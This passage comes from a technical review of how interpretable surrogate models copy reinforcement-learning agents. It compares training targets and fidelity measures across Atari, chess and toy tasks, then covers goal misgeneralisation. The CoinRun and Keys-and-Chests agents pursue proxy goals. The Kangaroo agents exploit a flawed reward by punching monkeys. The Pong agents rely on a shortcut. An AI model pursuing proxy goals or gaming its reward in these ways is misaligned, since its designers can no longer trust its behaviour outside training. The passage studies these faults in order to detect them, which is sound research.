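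| Q*bert | 147.6% | 122.2% | 155.0% |

The copies trained on softmax probabilities scored highest in all four games, though the researchers had also used these games to choose their settings. In Freeway and Pong, the choice of training target had little effect on the score. In Breakout, the copy trained on Q-values got only a third of the agent's score, even though training had made its squared error small.

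Squared error gives little weight to the differences that decide the agent's choice. Atari agents act many times a second, so the gaps between their action values are usually tiny, while the values of different states can be far apart. Suppose state values range from 0 to 10, but the values of moving left and moving right differ by only 0.02 in any one state. A copy that gives both actions the midpoint has learned nothing about which way to move, yet it is off by only 0.01 on each, a squared error of 0.0001. If the copy is off by 0.1 on the state's overall value, the squared error is 0.01, a hundred times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the overall value, which has no effect on the choice.

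The softmax formula keeps only the differences between the actions' values. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between two actions produces probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, which is a clear signal. A difference of 0.001 produces about 52 and 48 percent, so a near-tie remains a near-tie. A label that names only the best action gives that action 100 percent in both cases. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this can amplify noise in the agent's training, because the copy has to learn which action came out ahead in every near-tie.

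These results concern training targets for copies that will play the game. Rusu and colleagues didn't report how often the copies chose the agent's action, so the table doesn't show which copy was most faithful. In Q*bert, all three copies outscored the agent, and the one trained on Q-values came closest to the agent's score.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, partly because squared error is no longer the obvious way to learn values. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible values into bins and trained networks to predict a probability for each bin. The label is a small bell curve centred on the correct value, and the network's estimate is the average over the bins. This method beat squared error on Atari games, simulated robot tasks and Wordle. Most of these experiments trained agents instead of copying them, and some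 of the advantage came from handling randomness better, since the two methods did about equally well when the researchers removed a source of randomness from the Atari games. Still, the poor result in Breakout may be due more to squared error than to the use of Q-values as a target.

### Copying a chess engine

The most thorough comparison of targets is in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) copied Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches many moves ahead. They used Stockfish much like a DQN, although it isn't a trained agent of that kind. It estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which serves as a Q-value, and the researchers took the move with the highest estimate as its choice.

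The positions came from games between people on the website Lichess. The researchers trained three networks, each with 9 million parameters. One learned the value of each legal move, another learned the value of each position, and the third learned only Stockfish's best move. The network trained on positions chooses a move by evaluating every position it could move to and picking the worst one for the opponent. The researchers tested all three networks on about 62,000 positions from new games and on 1,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found the entire sequence of moves.

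| Training target | Chose Stockfish's move | Kendall's τ | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% |
| State values | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% |
| Best moves | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% |

The network trained only on Stockfish's best moves was the worst at predicting them. Its action agreement was less than two percentage points below that of the network trained on state values, but the state-value network had nearly twice the ranking agreement and solved 12 percentage points more of the puzzles. Measuring only action agreement would have made the two networks look almost equivalent.

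This first comparison favoured the network trained on action values, because each of the roughly 30 legal moves in a position provides a training example. A million games gave 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million state values or best moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 40 million examples for each network. The network trained on state values then did slightly better than the one trained on action values at choosing Stockfish's move and solving puzzles. The network trained on action values kept its lead only on Kendall's τ, which makes sense because learning the value of every move indirectly teaches it to rank them.

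The researchers also had the networks play one another and calculated their Elo ratings. A player rated 100 Elo higher than its opponent is expected to score about 64 percent of the available points. The table gives each network's rating relative to that of the network trained on best moves.

| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
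| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 0 | 0 |

So the extra examples explain why action values led in playing strength, but not why they led in ranking. They are an advantage for someone explaining a DQN, because the DQN calculates a Q-value for every action anyway. With Stockfish, they required a separate calculation for each move.

Training on best moves remained about 250 points behind even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a best move contains less information than a value, and suspect that training on probabilities for all moves would largely close the gap. They didn't test this, but the Atari results are consistent with it.

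Even the best τ in the first table is low. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.259 would mean that the network put 63 percent of pairs of moves in Stockfish's order, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The network also picked Stockfish's top move out of about 30 moves 63 percent of the time, which is far harder to do by chance. τ is probably low partly because most legal moves are bad. Many of them leave almost no chance of winning, so τ includes a lot of near-ties between them.

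Other training choices mattered about as much as the target. Replacing the binned values with squared error lowered action agreement from 61.8 to 58.9 percent, a much smaller drop than in Breakout, perhaps because a single chess move often changes the chance of winning by a lot. The choice of positions had a larger effect. The researchers normally included each position once, regardless of how many games it appeared in. When they included positions as often as people reached them, action agreement on the same test fell from 63.0 to 48.2 percent, and the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Both drops are larger than the difference between the best and worst targets.

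### Where the value copies went wrong

Copying values caused odd play in positions that were already won. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced mate to a 100 percent chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same value. In one game, a network passed up the mate in three and began the mate in five, with nothing to make it follow the same plan on the next move. Indecisive play like this sometimes led to draws or even losses. The researchers fixed the problem by consulting Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had estimates above 99 percent. The value error in such positions is close to zero, so it does not reveal the problem.

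The estimates were also meaningless for moves outside the training data. The researchers let the network trained on action values choose among all 1,968 moves that their notation allowed, including illegal ones. Its choice was legal in only 0.5 percent of test positions, compared with 99.5 percent for the network trained on best moves. Stockfish gives no value to illegal moves, so training never corrected the network's estimates for them. This didn't affect play, because the program normally considers only legal moves. But it shows that a surrogate may misrepresent how an agent values options that the training data never included.

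A larger network, with 270 million parameters and ten times as many games, solved 95.4 percent of a bigger set of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating on Lichess was 2,895 against people but 2,299 against other programs, although the two ratings may not be comparable. Strong players who reviewed its games for Ruoss and colleagues found that it often chose the same moves as Stockfish but had a distinct style, with frequent sacrifices of pieces for long-term advantage. Someone who studied the network to learn about Stockfish would therefore predict many of its moves correctly but misjudge its style. In one game the network strongly favoured a rook capture and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish correctly rated it as worse. One move later, the network's estimate had reversed. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

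### One system, two different choices

An agent that has both a policy and a value function may not have a single set of preferences to copy. For example, the chess program AlphaZero has a network with two outputs. The policy output predicts which moves a search would favour, and the value output predicts who will win. The full program combines them in a search over future moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, has the same design.

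Ruoss and colleagues tested the outputs separately, without the search. One version of the program played the move with the highest policy probability, and the other played the move that led to the position with the best value. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a new Leela network, Leela-CF, and an older one. The Elo ratings come from two tournaments and are only roughly comparable between them.

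| Network | Elo, policy output | Elo, value output | Puzzles, policy output | Puzzles, value output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2024 test) | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Leela (2024 test) | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Older Leela network (2026 test) | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Leela-CF (2026 test) | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

AlphaZero's policy and value outputs must have led to different moves in at least 26 percent of the puzzles, because their scores differ by that much. A surrogate that copied either output perfectly would therefore be a poor copy of the other. It would also not be a copy of AlphaZero as it normally plays, because the full program searches before choosing a move. With search, it solved 95.6 percent of the puzzles.

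Part of the difference comes from the test itself. To play from values, the program has to evaluate the position after every legal move, in effect looking one move ahead. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 20 times as much computation as using the policy output once. The results therefore don't show that the two outputs reflect different goals, but they do show that a report of high fidelity to such a system has to specify which output the surrogate copied. The gap is much smaller in Leela-CF, at 3.7 points on the puzzles, so the two outputs may become more consistent as networks improve.

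Performance on selected positions can be a poor guide to performance in general. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a version of the new Leela network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Puzzles are unusual positions because there is a winning move to find. A fidelity score on states that researchers chose to answer a particular question may be just as unrepresentative of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

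In the same experiment, when the original network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71 percent of the time. Action agreement would treat these near misses like any other mistake, while a ranking would reveal them. The probabilities can reveal further differences. Miłosz and colleagues had also trained versions of the network by having it play against itself, with different penalties for departing from the original's probabilities. Two of these versions each solved 62 to 63 percent of the hardest puzzles, but one gave the winning sequences a probability typically 33 percent higher than the other did.

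### Low value error and poor play

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether a surrogate with accurate Q-values also behaves like the agent. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, they copied the Q-values of DQN agents in three simple games. The agent has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill in Mountain Car, keep a pole balanced in Cart Pole, and steer a bird between pipes in Flappy Bird.

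Their own surrogate, the Linear Model U-Tree, uses a separate tree for each action, with a linear equation in each leaf instead of a single number. After each small batch of data, it adjusts the equations to reduce the squared error in the Q-values. If a leaf's equation has stopped improving, the tree splits that leaf with the test that best separates high Q-values from low ones.

The researchers compared the U-Tree with five other kinds of tree. CART and the two M5 methods fit all the data at once, while the two FIMT methods update a tree after every example. CART and M5-RT put a number in each leaf, and M5-MT puts an equation there. All the trees learned from states the agent had visited throughout its training, labelled with the finished agent's Q-values. The researchers also trained a second U-Tree on new games played by the finished agent, with some random moves that became rarer over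 time.

The table gives the average error in the Q-values and then the average return.

| Surrogate | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN agent | – / −126 | – / 176 | – / 123 |
| CART | 0.284 / −157 | 15.97 / 101 | 0.018 / 79 |
| M5-RT | 0.265 / −200 | 25.74 / 66 | 0.027 / 42 |
| M5-MT | 0.183 / −179 | 19.06 / 50 | 0.016 / 78 |
| FIMT | 3.766 / −190 | 43.45 / 43 | too slow to run |
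| FIMT with adaptive filters | 2.760 / −197 | 31.78 / 37 | too slow to run |
| U-Tree, agent's training data | 0.467 / −155 | 13.83 / 146 | 0.019 / 98 |
| U-Tree, new games | 0.475 / −150 | 14.23 / 148 | 0.024 / 103 |

In Mountain Car, M5-MT had the lowest error by a wide margin. The U-Tree trained on the same data had more than twice the error but got up the hill sooner. M5-RT had a slightly lower error than CART but never got up the hill, since its return of −200 means the car ran out of time. M5-MT also had the lowest error in Flappy Bird, but both U-Trees had higher returns. Cart Pole was the only game where the model with the lowest error also had one of the best returns, and even there M5-MT had a lower error than M5-RT but a worse return.

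Liu, Schulte and colleagues concluded that perfect fidelity would guarantee matching play but approximate fidelity doesn't. They attribute this to the training data. An agent makes many poor moves early in its training, so the records contain many states that a skilled agent would seldom enter. CART and M5 fit all the records equally well, while the U-Tree more closely fits the recent ones, which came from an agent that had become good at the game. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that CART and M5 tended to make mistakes at critical moments, such as when the pole was tilting quickly to one side.

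All the labels came from the finished agent, so they weren't the problem. The trees that fit everything at once had accurate Q-values on average, but that average was over states that mattered little to the finished agent. Their errors may also have been large compared with the action gaps, as in the earlier example of three surrogates in one state. We can't tell from the published figures, which include neither the gaps nor the action agreement. The error in the last row also can't be compared directly with the others, because the researchers measured it on different states.

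Other trees have since replaced these, and the U-Trees were not simple, with about 230 to 660 leaves. But the experiment is still one of the few that report both value error and playing performance for several readable surrogates of the same agent.

### One tree for actions, values and movement

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) builds trees whose leaves each predict the agent's action, the state value, and how the state will change in the next step. The values come from the rewards the agent went on to earn, so the method works even for an agent with no critic. They therefore measure how well the agent does in each state, not what its own network estimates.

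An ordinary decision tree chooses each test so that the examples on either side are as alike as possible. It uses a measure of how mixed a group is, called *impurity*. For values, this is the variance. For actions, it is the chance that two examples picked at random from the group have different actions. If a test divides $n$ examples with impurity $I$ into groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$ with impurities $I_0$ and $I_1$, the improvement is

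$$\Delta = I - \frac{n_0 I_0 + n_1 I_1}{n}.$$

TripleTree calculates this improvement separately for actions ($A$), values ($V$) and changes of state, or derivatives ($D$). It then picks the test with the highest weighted total:

$$\theta_A\frac{\Delta_A}{I_A^{\text{root}}}+\theta_V\frac{\Delta_V}{I_V^{\text{root}}}+\theta_D\frac{\Delta_D}{I_D^{\text{root}}}.$$

Dividing by the impurity of the whole dataset, $I^{\text{root}}$, puts the three improvements on the same scale. The researcher chooses the weights θ, and different choices can produce very different trees from the same data. Suppose one test removes 10 percent of the impurity in actions, 40 percent in values and 20 percent in changes of state, while another removes 50, 5 and 20 percent. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first test scores 0.30 and the second 0.17. If only actions count, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50.

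Bewley and Lawry tried this on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state is the car's position and speed, and the car can only accelerate slightly to the left or right. It earns a reward for speed and a reward or penalty for hitting each wall. They calculated the best policy for four versions of the rewards, recorded 10,000 steps of each, and grew trees with up to 200 leaves.

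As expected, a tree predicted each of the three things best when it used only that thing to choose its tests. Trees that weighted all three equally needed more leaves to predict actions and changes of state well, but by 200 leaves their errors on these were almost as low as those of the specialised trees. Equal weights increased the error more for values. In parts of the road, the value varied a lot while the car kept accelerating in the same direction, so a test that helped predict values didn't help predict actions. This conflict was greatest for one of the four policies. After trying 21 sets of weights, the researchers chose 0.2 for actions, 0.6 for values and 0.2 for changes of state, which kept the worst of the three errors low.

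This result means that a small tree can't be equally good at everything, so the choice of training target matters. If a car that is about to crash and one that is safe are both accelerating to the right, separating them doesn't help a tree that copies only actions. The road was an easy case in some respects, because it had only two state features and two actions. Acceleration is also itself a change of state, so trees built to predict changes of state were good at predicting actions too.

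Bewley and Lawry then used the method on a more complicated agent, which landed a spacecraft in LunarLander and had the best score in a public collection. They gave the three predictions equal weight and chose a tree with 450 leaves. The task is symmetrical, but the tree showed that the agent earned more when it approached from the left. Approaches from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, after which the craft had to shuffle along the ground. The agent also tended to overshoot when it straightened up from a tilt to one side but not the other. The surrogate exposed a flaw in an agent with a high return, and Bewley and Lawry needed the values and the movement as well as the actions to find it. The flaw was in the agent's skill, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would reveal a wrong goal.

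### High agreement, different behaviour

The largest of the simulated driving trees described earlier agreed almost perfectly with the original policies but crashed more often than medium-sized ones, partly because errors can compound when the copy chooses the actions.

Suppose a copy disagrees with its agent on one step in a thousand, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. The chance that it gets through the run without a disagreement is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the copy recovers at once from every mistake, it makes an average of one mistake per run. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where every later action is wrong too. Step $t$ then goes wrong if there was a mistake at any point up to $t$, and the average number of wrong steps is

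$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 368.$$

The copy's agreement on the agent's recorded states is 99.9 percent in both cases. When mistakes are rare enough, the worst-case sum is roughly half the error rate multiplied by the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run quadruples the sum. VIPER was designed to remove this quadratic growth.

Compounding errors explain how an accurate tree can crash, but not why a larger tree should crash more than a smaller one. The largest trees may have used their extra leaves to fit details of the recorded drives, while the broader rules in medium-sized trees happened to work better once the car had left the usual route. If so, the extra leaves improved predictions of the recorded driving but made the trees drive worse. Someone who only wanted to predict the original policy's next action on its own route might still prefer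 the largest tree.

Bewley describes a similar result from a Mario game. Coppens and colleagues (2019) trained soft decision trees, in which each test sends a state partly down both branches, to match an agent on the states it visited. They then let the trees play. As the trees grew, their reward levelled off at about 30 percent below the agent's. Adding a seventh level of tests doubled the tree's size without improving its play. The result bears more on how to score a copy than on what to train it to match. A tree's reward can stop rising whether or not its agreement with the agent is still improving, so neither measure can replace the other.

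In the SILVER study by Qian and Zhao, a logistic regression fitted to a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9 percent agreement with the agent but played badly. A decision tree fitted to a DQN agent in RoadRunner had 54.7 percent agreement but outplayed its agent. These results show that a surrogate can score well on one measure and badly on the other. They don't show that raising agreement would make a surrogate play worse, because the surrogates, agents and games all differed. The agreement scores aren't comparable either, since Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and RoadRunner has 18.

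To build the training set, Qian and Zhao calculated how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choices, grouped the states by these contributions, and looked for one state on the border between each pair of groups. They labeled each of these states with the agent's action, which gave 36 training examples in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in RoadRunner. If a model can match an agent on 82.9 percent of states after seeing 36 examples, the agent may have repeated a few actions most of the time.

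In the LunarLander results from *ReShap*, the tree had higher agreement than the regression but a much lower return. These results are stronger evidence that the measures conflict, because both surrogates copied the same agent in the same game.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A surrogate can also match an agent's actions while relying on something the agent ignores. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem and gives the example of a driver who brakes for pedestrians in a car whose dashboard light comes on during braking. A copy trained on recordings that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well, but the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

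The error can have almost no effect on the usual scores. Suppose a recorded drive has 200 steps, and the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row. The light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. A copy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets only two steps wrong, the first step of braking and the first step after it ends, so its action agreement is 99 percent. But if the copy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light never comes on.

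Value-weighted agreement may also miss the problem if researchers measure it on the driver's own states. There, it measures the value lost if the copy misses the first moment of braking and the driver then takes over, which is usually small because the car brakes only one step late. The full loss appears only in states the copy reaches by itself, where the pedestrian is much closer and the light is still off. Copying Q-values instead of actions doesn't solve the problem, since the light also predicts the Q-values well once braking has begun.

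De Haan and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, several Atari games and a simulated hopping robot by giving some copies the agent's previous action as an extra input. Agents often repeat their last action, so this input helps predict the next one. But the copies that received it generally did worse when they had to act for themselves.

They trained a policy that could work with any selection of the available features, then found the right selection either by letting the policy act and observing its return or by asking the expert what it would do in a few well-chosen states. The second method is more suitable for explaining an agent, because the policy with the best return may use different features from the agent. In the driving example, a researcher could show the agent a clear road with the light on and a pedestrian with the light off. If the agent brakes only for the pedestrian, the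 surrogate is wrong to rely on the light.

This also somewhat supports training surrogates with DAgger or VIPER, despite Bewley's objection that they learn from states the agent may never visit. A copy that follows the light soon reaches a pedestrian with the light off, and the agent's label for that state contradicts the copy's rule. In the agent's own recordings, each such state lasts only one step.

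When the surrogate is meant to reveal a goal, causal confusion can also cause a false alarm. For example, a robot's goal may be to reach the loading dock, in a building where the dock has a green door. A tree may test for the door's colour because it is easy to detect, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that the robot has learned to pursue green doors. On recordings from that building, the tree could still have perfect action and ranking agreement and zero value error.

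## Experiments on agents known to pursue the wrong goal

When a surrogate decision tree tests whether a door is green, the test may reflect the robot's goal or only a coincidence in the recordings. Agents with a known wrong goal help distinguish the two, because we know what a faithful surrogate should reveal about them.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations in agents with deep neural networks. The rewards in their experiments were correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal because a *proxy goal* earned much the same reward during training. In a capability failure, by contrast, an agent gets stuck or acts at random in the new environment.

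Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal way to tell these two failures apart, using artificial runs on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how well each run was predicted by two explanations, one in which the agent was heading for some square and occasionally slipped, and another in which it followed a fixed rule about what to do when it faced a wall, an empty cell or the goal. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was 0.9999 for runs that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for runs that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The calculation depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, because it covers only agents that mostly move towards what they want. It also requires too much computation for complex environments, so for video games the researchers guessed the agent's goal and tested the guess by changing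 the game.

### Three goals in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

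Moving the coin doesn't always reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because the agent may run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 50,000 test levels, in which the standard agent did only 3.63 percent better than a baseline that ignores the coin. A corrected agent got the coin 71.7 percent of the time, 16.2 percent better than the baseline, so the baseline must have got it in more than half of the levels.

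The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor behaved as if its goal was to move right, which matched neither the critic's estimates nor the designers' goal, which was for the agent to get the coin.

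"Goal" may be too strong a word for some of this. In training, every successful run ended at the coin, so the actor never had to choose what to do beyond the wall. Continuing past it may be closer to a habit than a goal. The critic predicts reward, and reward had always come next to the wall. Still, anyone who used the critic's values to predict what the agent would do at the wall would have been wrong every time.

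The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared most of their network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that actors and critics with separate networks systematically extract different information about their environment, and that the critic affects which data the agent collects during training. A critic's values may therefore help explain how an actor came to behave as it does, even where they don't predict its behaviour.

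### What surrogates would show on training levels

No published experiment appears to have fitted surrogates to these CoinRun agents, so we can only infer from how the actor and critic behaved what each kind of surrogate would show.

Suppose someone fits a tree to the actor's choices on ordinary training levels. The tree might consist of rules for jumping over obstacles and an instruction to go right otherwise, and its action agreement could be close to perfect. It never tests where the coin is, but the same tree could fit an agent that pursued the coin, because the coin is always to the right and a test for it would add nothing. If the tree did include such a test, that wouldn't be good evidence that the agent pursues the coin either, because of the causal confusion described earlier.

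A tree fitted to the critic's values has the same problem and is more misleading. It needs features that predict how close the agent is to the end of the level, and the distance to the coin works as well as the distance to the wall. If the tree-building algorithm happens to pick the distance to the coin, the value error could be tiny and the reader would conclude that the agent has learned the intended goal.

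Rankings don't help on these levels, as three simplified agents illustrate. The first agent's goal is to reach the coin, the second's is to move right and the third's is to reach the wall. Each can go right, stay or go left, and ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal.

| Situation | Wants the coin | Wants to move right | Wants the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | right, stay, left | right, stay, left | right, stay, left |
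| Coin behind the agent, wall ahead | left, stay, right | right, stay, left | right, stay, left |
| At a permeable wall, coin behind | left, stay, right | right, stay, left | stay, then left and right equally |

On the training level, all three agents have the same ranking, so a surrogate with a perfect Kendall's τ for one has a perfect τ for the others. Moving the coin distinguishes the designers' goal from the other two, but distinguishing the actor's apparent goal from the critic's requires the permeable wall.

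### What surrogates would show on shifted levels

A decision tree that copies the agent's actions would show the fault clearly on levels where the coin is behind the agent, because the agent goes right when someone who wanted the coin would turn back. The tree needs the coin's position among its features, or the reader won't know that the agent has walked away from it. The levels also have to place the coin off the agent's usual route.

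The same tree would be little help in explaining why the agent goes right. Moving right and seeking the wall produce the same actions until the agent reaches the wall, so a surrogate matched to the agent's actions could show that the agent isn't pursuing the coin without showing what its actual goal is.

A surrogate of the critic would also show that the coin doesn't matter, provided that someone trained or tested it on images with and without coins. This might not require new runs, since the critic can evaluate edited images. But the surrogate would indicate that the wall is the agent's goal, and would wrongly predict that the agent stops there. This error would matter if, for example, the designers of the delivery robot relied on the robot to stop at the edge of a building where someone had left a door open.

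A more worrying case is a critic that has learned the right values while the actor has not. Langosco and colleagues warn that this could happen, although it didn't in CoinRun. A surrogate with zero value error would then show high values around the coin, and a reader would conclude that the agent was seeking the coin even though it walked past it.

Small value errors can also change the order of the actions, as in the earlier examples with narrow action gaps. The agents in these experiments used a γ of 0.999, so an agent certain to reach the coin would have a state value of about 9.90 ten steps away and 9.91 nine steps away. A surrogate with an average error of 0.1 could show that value rises towards the right-hand end and still rank left and right wrongly in many states.

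It may be better to pair the agent's actions with the rewards it goes on to earn, as Bewley and Lawry's trees do, than with the critic's estimates. Once the agent has passed the coin without taking it, and doesn't come back, its return is zero. A leaf for those states would combine "go right" with a value of zero, so a reader would see that the agent is competently heading somewhere that earns it no reward. The critic's high estimate for the wall would hide this.

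The CoinRun agent's critic estimates only state values, so an observer has to choose how to rank actions. The observer can use the actor's action probabilities, or use a simulator to find which state each action leads to and compare the critic's values for those states. At the permeable wall, the actor's probabilities would favour going right, while the critic's values would favour staying. High agreement with one ranking would therefore mean something very different from high agreement with the other.

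Even the standard agent got the coin slightly more often than the baseline, so it may have a weak attraction to coins that rarely changes its first choice. The actor's probabilities might reveal this attraction where its choices don't. Comparing those probabilities on the 950 images, as Langosco and colleagues did with the critic's values, would show whether a coin behind the agent makes turning back more likely. A surrogate fitted to the probabilities could preserve any such difference, while one fitted to chosen actions would lose it.

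### Keys, chests and ambiguous objects

The proxy and the intended goal matched perfectly during training in CoinRun, but not in Keys and Chests, another task in the same paper. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Some got distracted by the pictures of keys in the inventory at the top of the screen and spent the rest of the run trying to reach them.

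Value surrogates can also mislead here, because high values near keys don't always indicate a wrong goal. In the training mazes, a key is worth about as much as the chest it will open, discounted for the delay, so accurate Q-values would favour collecting keys even for an agent that pursued only chests. The high values become evidence of a wrong goal only once the agent holds enough keys for every remaining chest, since another key should then add nothing. A surrogate could reveal the fault if its features included the number of keys held and chests left, and if its data included mazes with spare keys. A tree that tested only the distance to the nearest key would miss it.

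Total reward isn't a sensitive test either. An agent that collects spare keys opens the chests later, but it still earns the full undiscounted reward if it eventually opens them all, so someone who compared only final scores could overlook most of the detour.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. A surrogate fitted to the training mazes could have described the target as "the line" or "the yellow thing" with equal accuracy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of test more systematically, measuring an agent's preferences between outcomes by placing two objects in each new environment and recording how often the agent chooses each one. Ranking the actions in a single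 training state can't substitute for this test, because ranking left above right shows a preference between objects only if different objects lie in those directions.

### The Pong agents that watched their opponent

A readable surrogate has exposed at least one fault nobody was looking for. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions in several readable stages. The agent receives a list of on-screen objects and their properties, such as position. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations, and VIPER distils that network into a decision tree.

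In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, although the researchers had expected it to compare the positions of the agent's paddle and the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 percent.

To confirm what the tree suggested, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the tree-based agents and ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, had not revealed this reliance on seeing the opponent. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, so the deep agents seemed to be using everything a good player would.

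Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, almost the same as the original agent's 17.2, so comparing returns there would not have shown which agent had the fault.

In Pong, an action-matched tree exposed the shortcut without any modified levels, which seems to contradict the inference about CoinRun. This was probably possible because the correlation in Pong wasn't perfect. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the two cues sometimes call for different actions, and VIPER could fit the tree to what the agent did at those moments. The tree also had the same readable inputs as the network it copied. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin was always next to the wall and the agents saw only pixels.

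A value-matched surrogate might have been less useful. Whether the agent is about to win or lose a point depends on where the ball is, so a tree fitted to accurate values would probably test the ball's position. A reader could easily conclude that the agent watches the ball when choosing how to move its paddle. This is again an inference, because the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of tree.

It is also unclear whether the Pong agents had a wrong goal, although Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment. An agent that plays at random when its opponent disappears isn't skilfully pursuing something else. This looks more like a capability failure caused by relying on the wrong cue, under the distinction Langosco and colleagues draw between goal and capability failures. The case is good evidence that a readable policy can expose a shortcut, but weaker evidence that it can expose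 a preference.

The same paper has a clearer example of an unintended goal. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to stay there and punch monkeys. After Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agent completed the level. Because the original reward was wrong, the agent's behaviour departed from what people wanted on ordinary levels, and a faithful copy of its actions, values or rankings could have shown the problem.

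### A readable policy in place of a surrogate

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, argue that training a decision tree as the agent is safer than distilling one afterwards. Their example is a small grid world with lava, where the goal is always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task, but its rules amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, and none was a general rule for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, both the tree and the neural networks they compared it with got stuck. Training on randomised levels produced a tree that recognised the goal and walked to it.

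As in Pong, a reader suspected the fault before anyone ran the modified test. Marton and colleagues say that distilled trees can't offer the same assurance, because distillation loses information. They measured the loss as the difference between the original policy's return and the tree's, divided by the spread of the returns. Anything above 0.8 counts as large. The loss was 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees and about zero for trees trained directly.

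That loss of performance doesn't show how often the distilled trees chose different actions. In the lava world itself, the distilled trees earned 0.952 and 0.954, about the same as the neural network's 0.951. So the argument for direct training may be sound in harder tasks, but the lava example doesn't show that a distilled tree would have hidden the fault. A directly trained tree also explains only its own behavior. If the agent already in use is a neural network, explaining it still requires a surrogate.

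### When the revealing levels are rare

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) studied how rare such levels can become before an agent learns the wrong goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall far short of the best possible performance on the intended goal.

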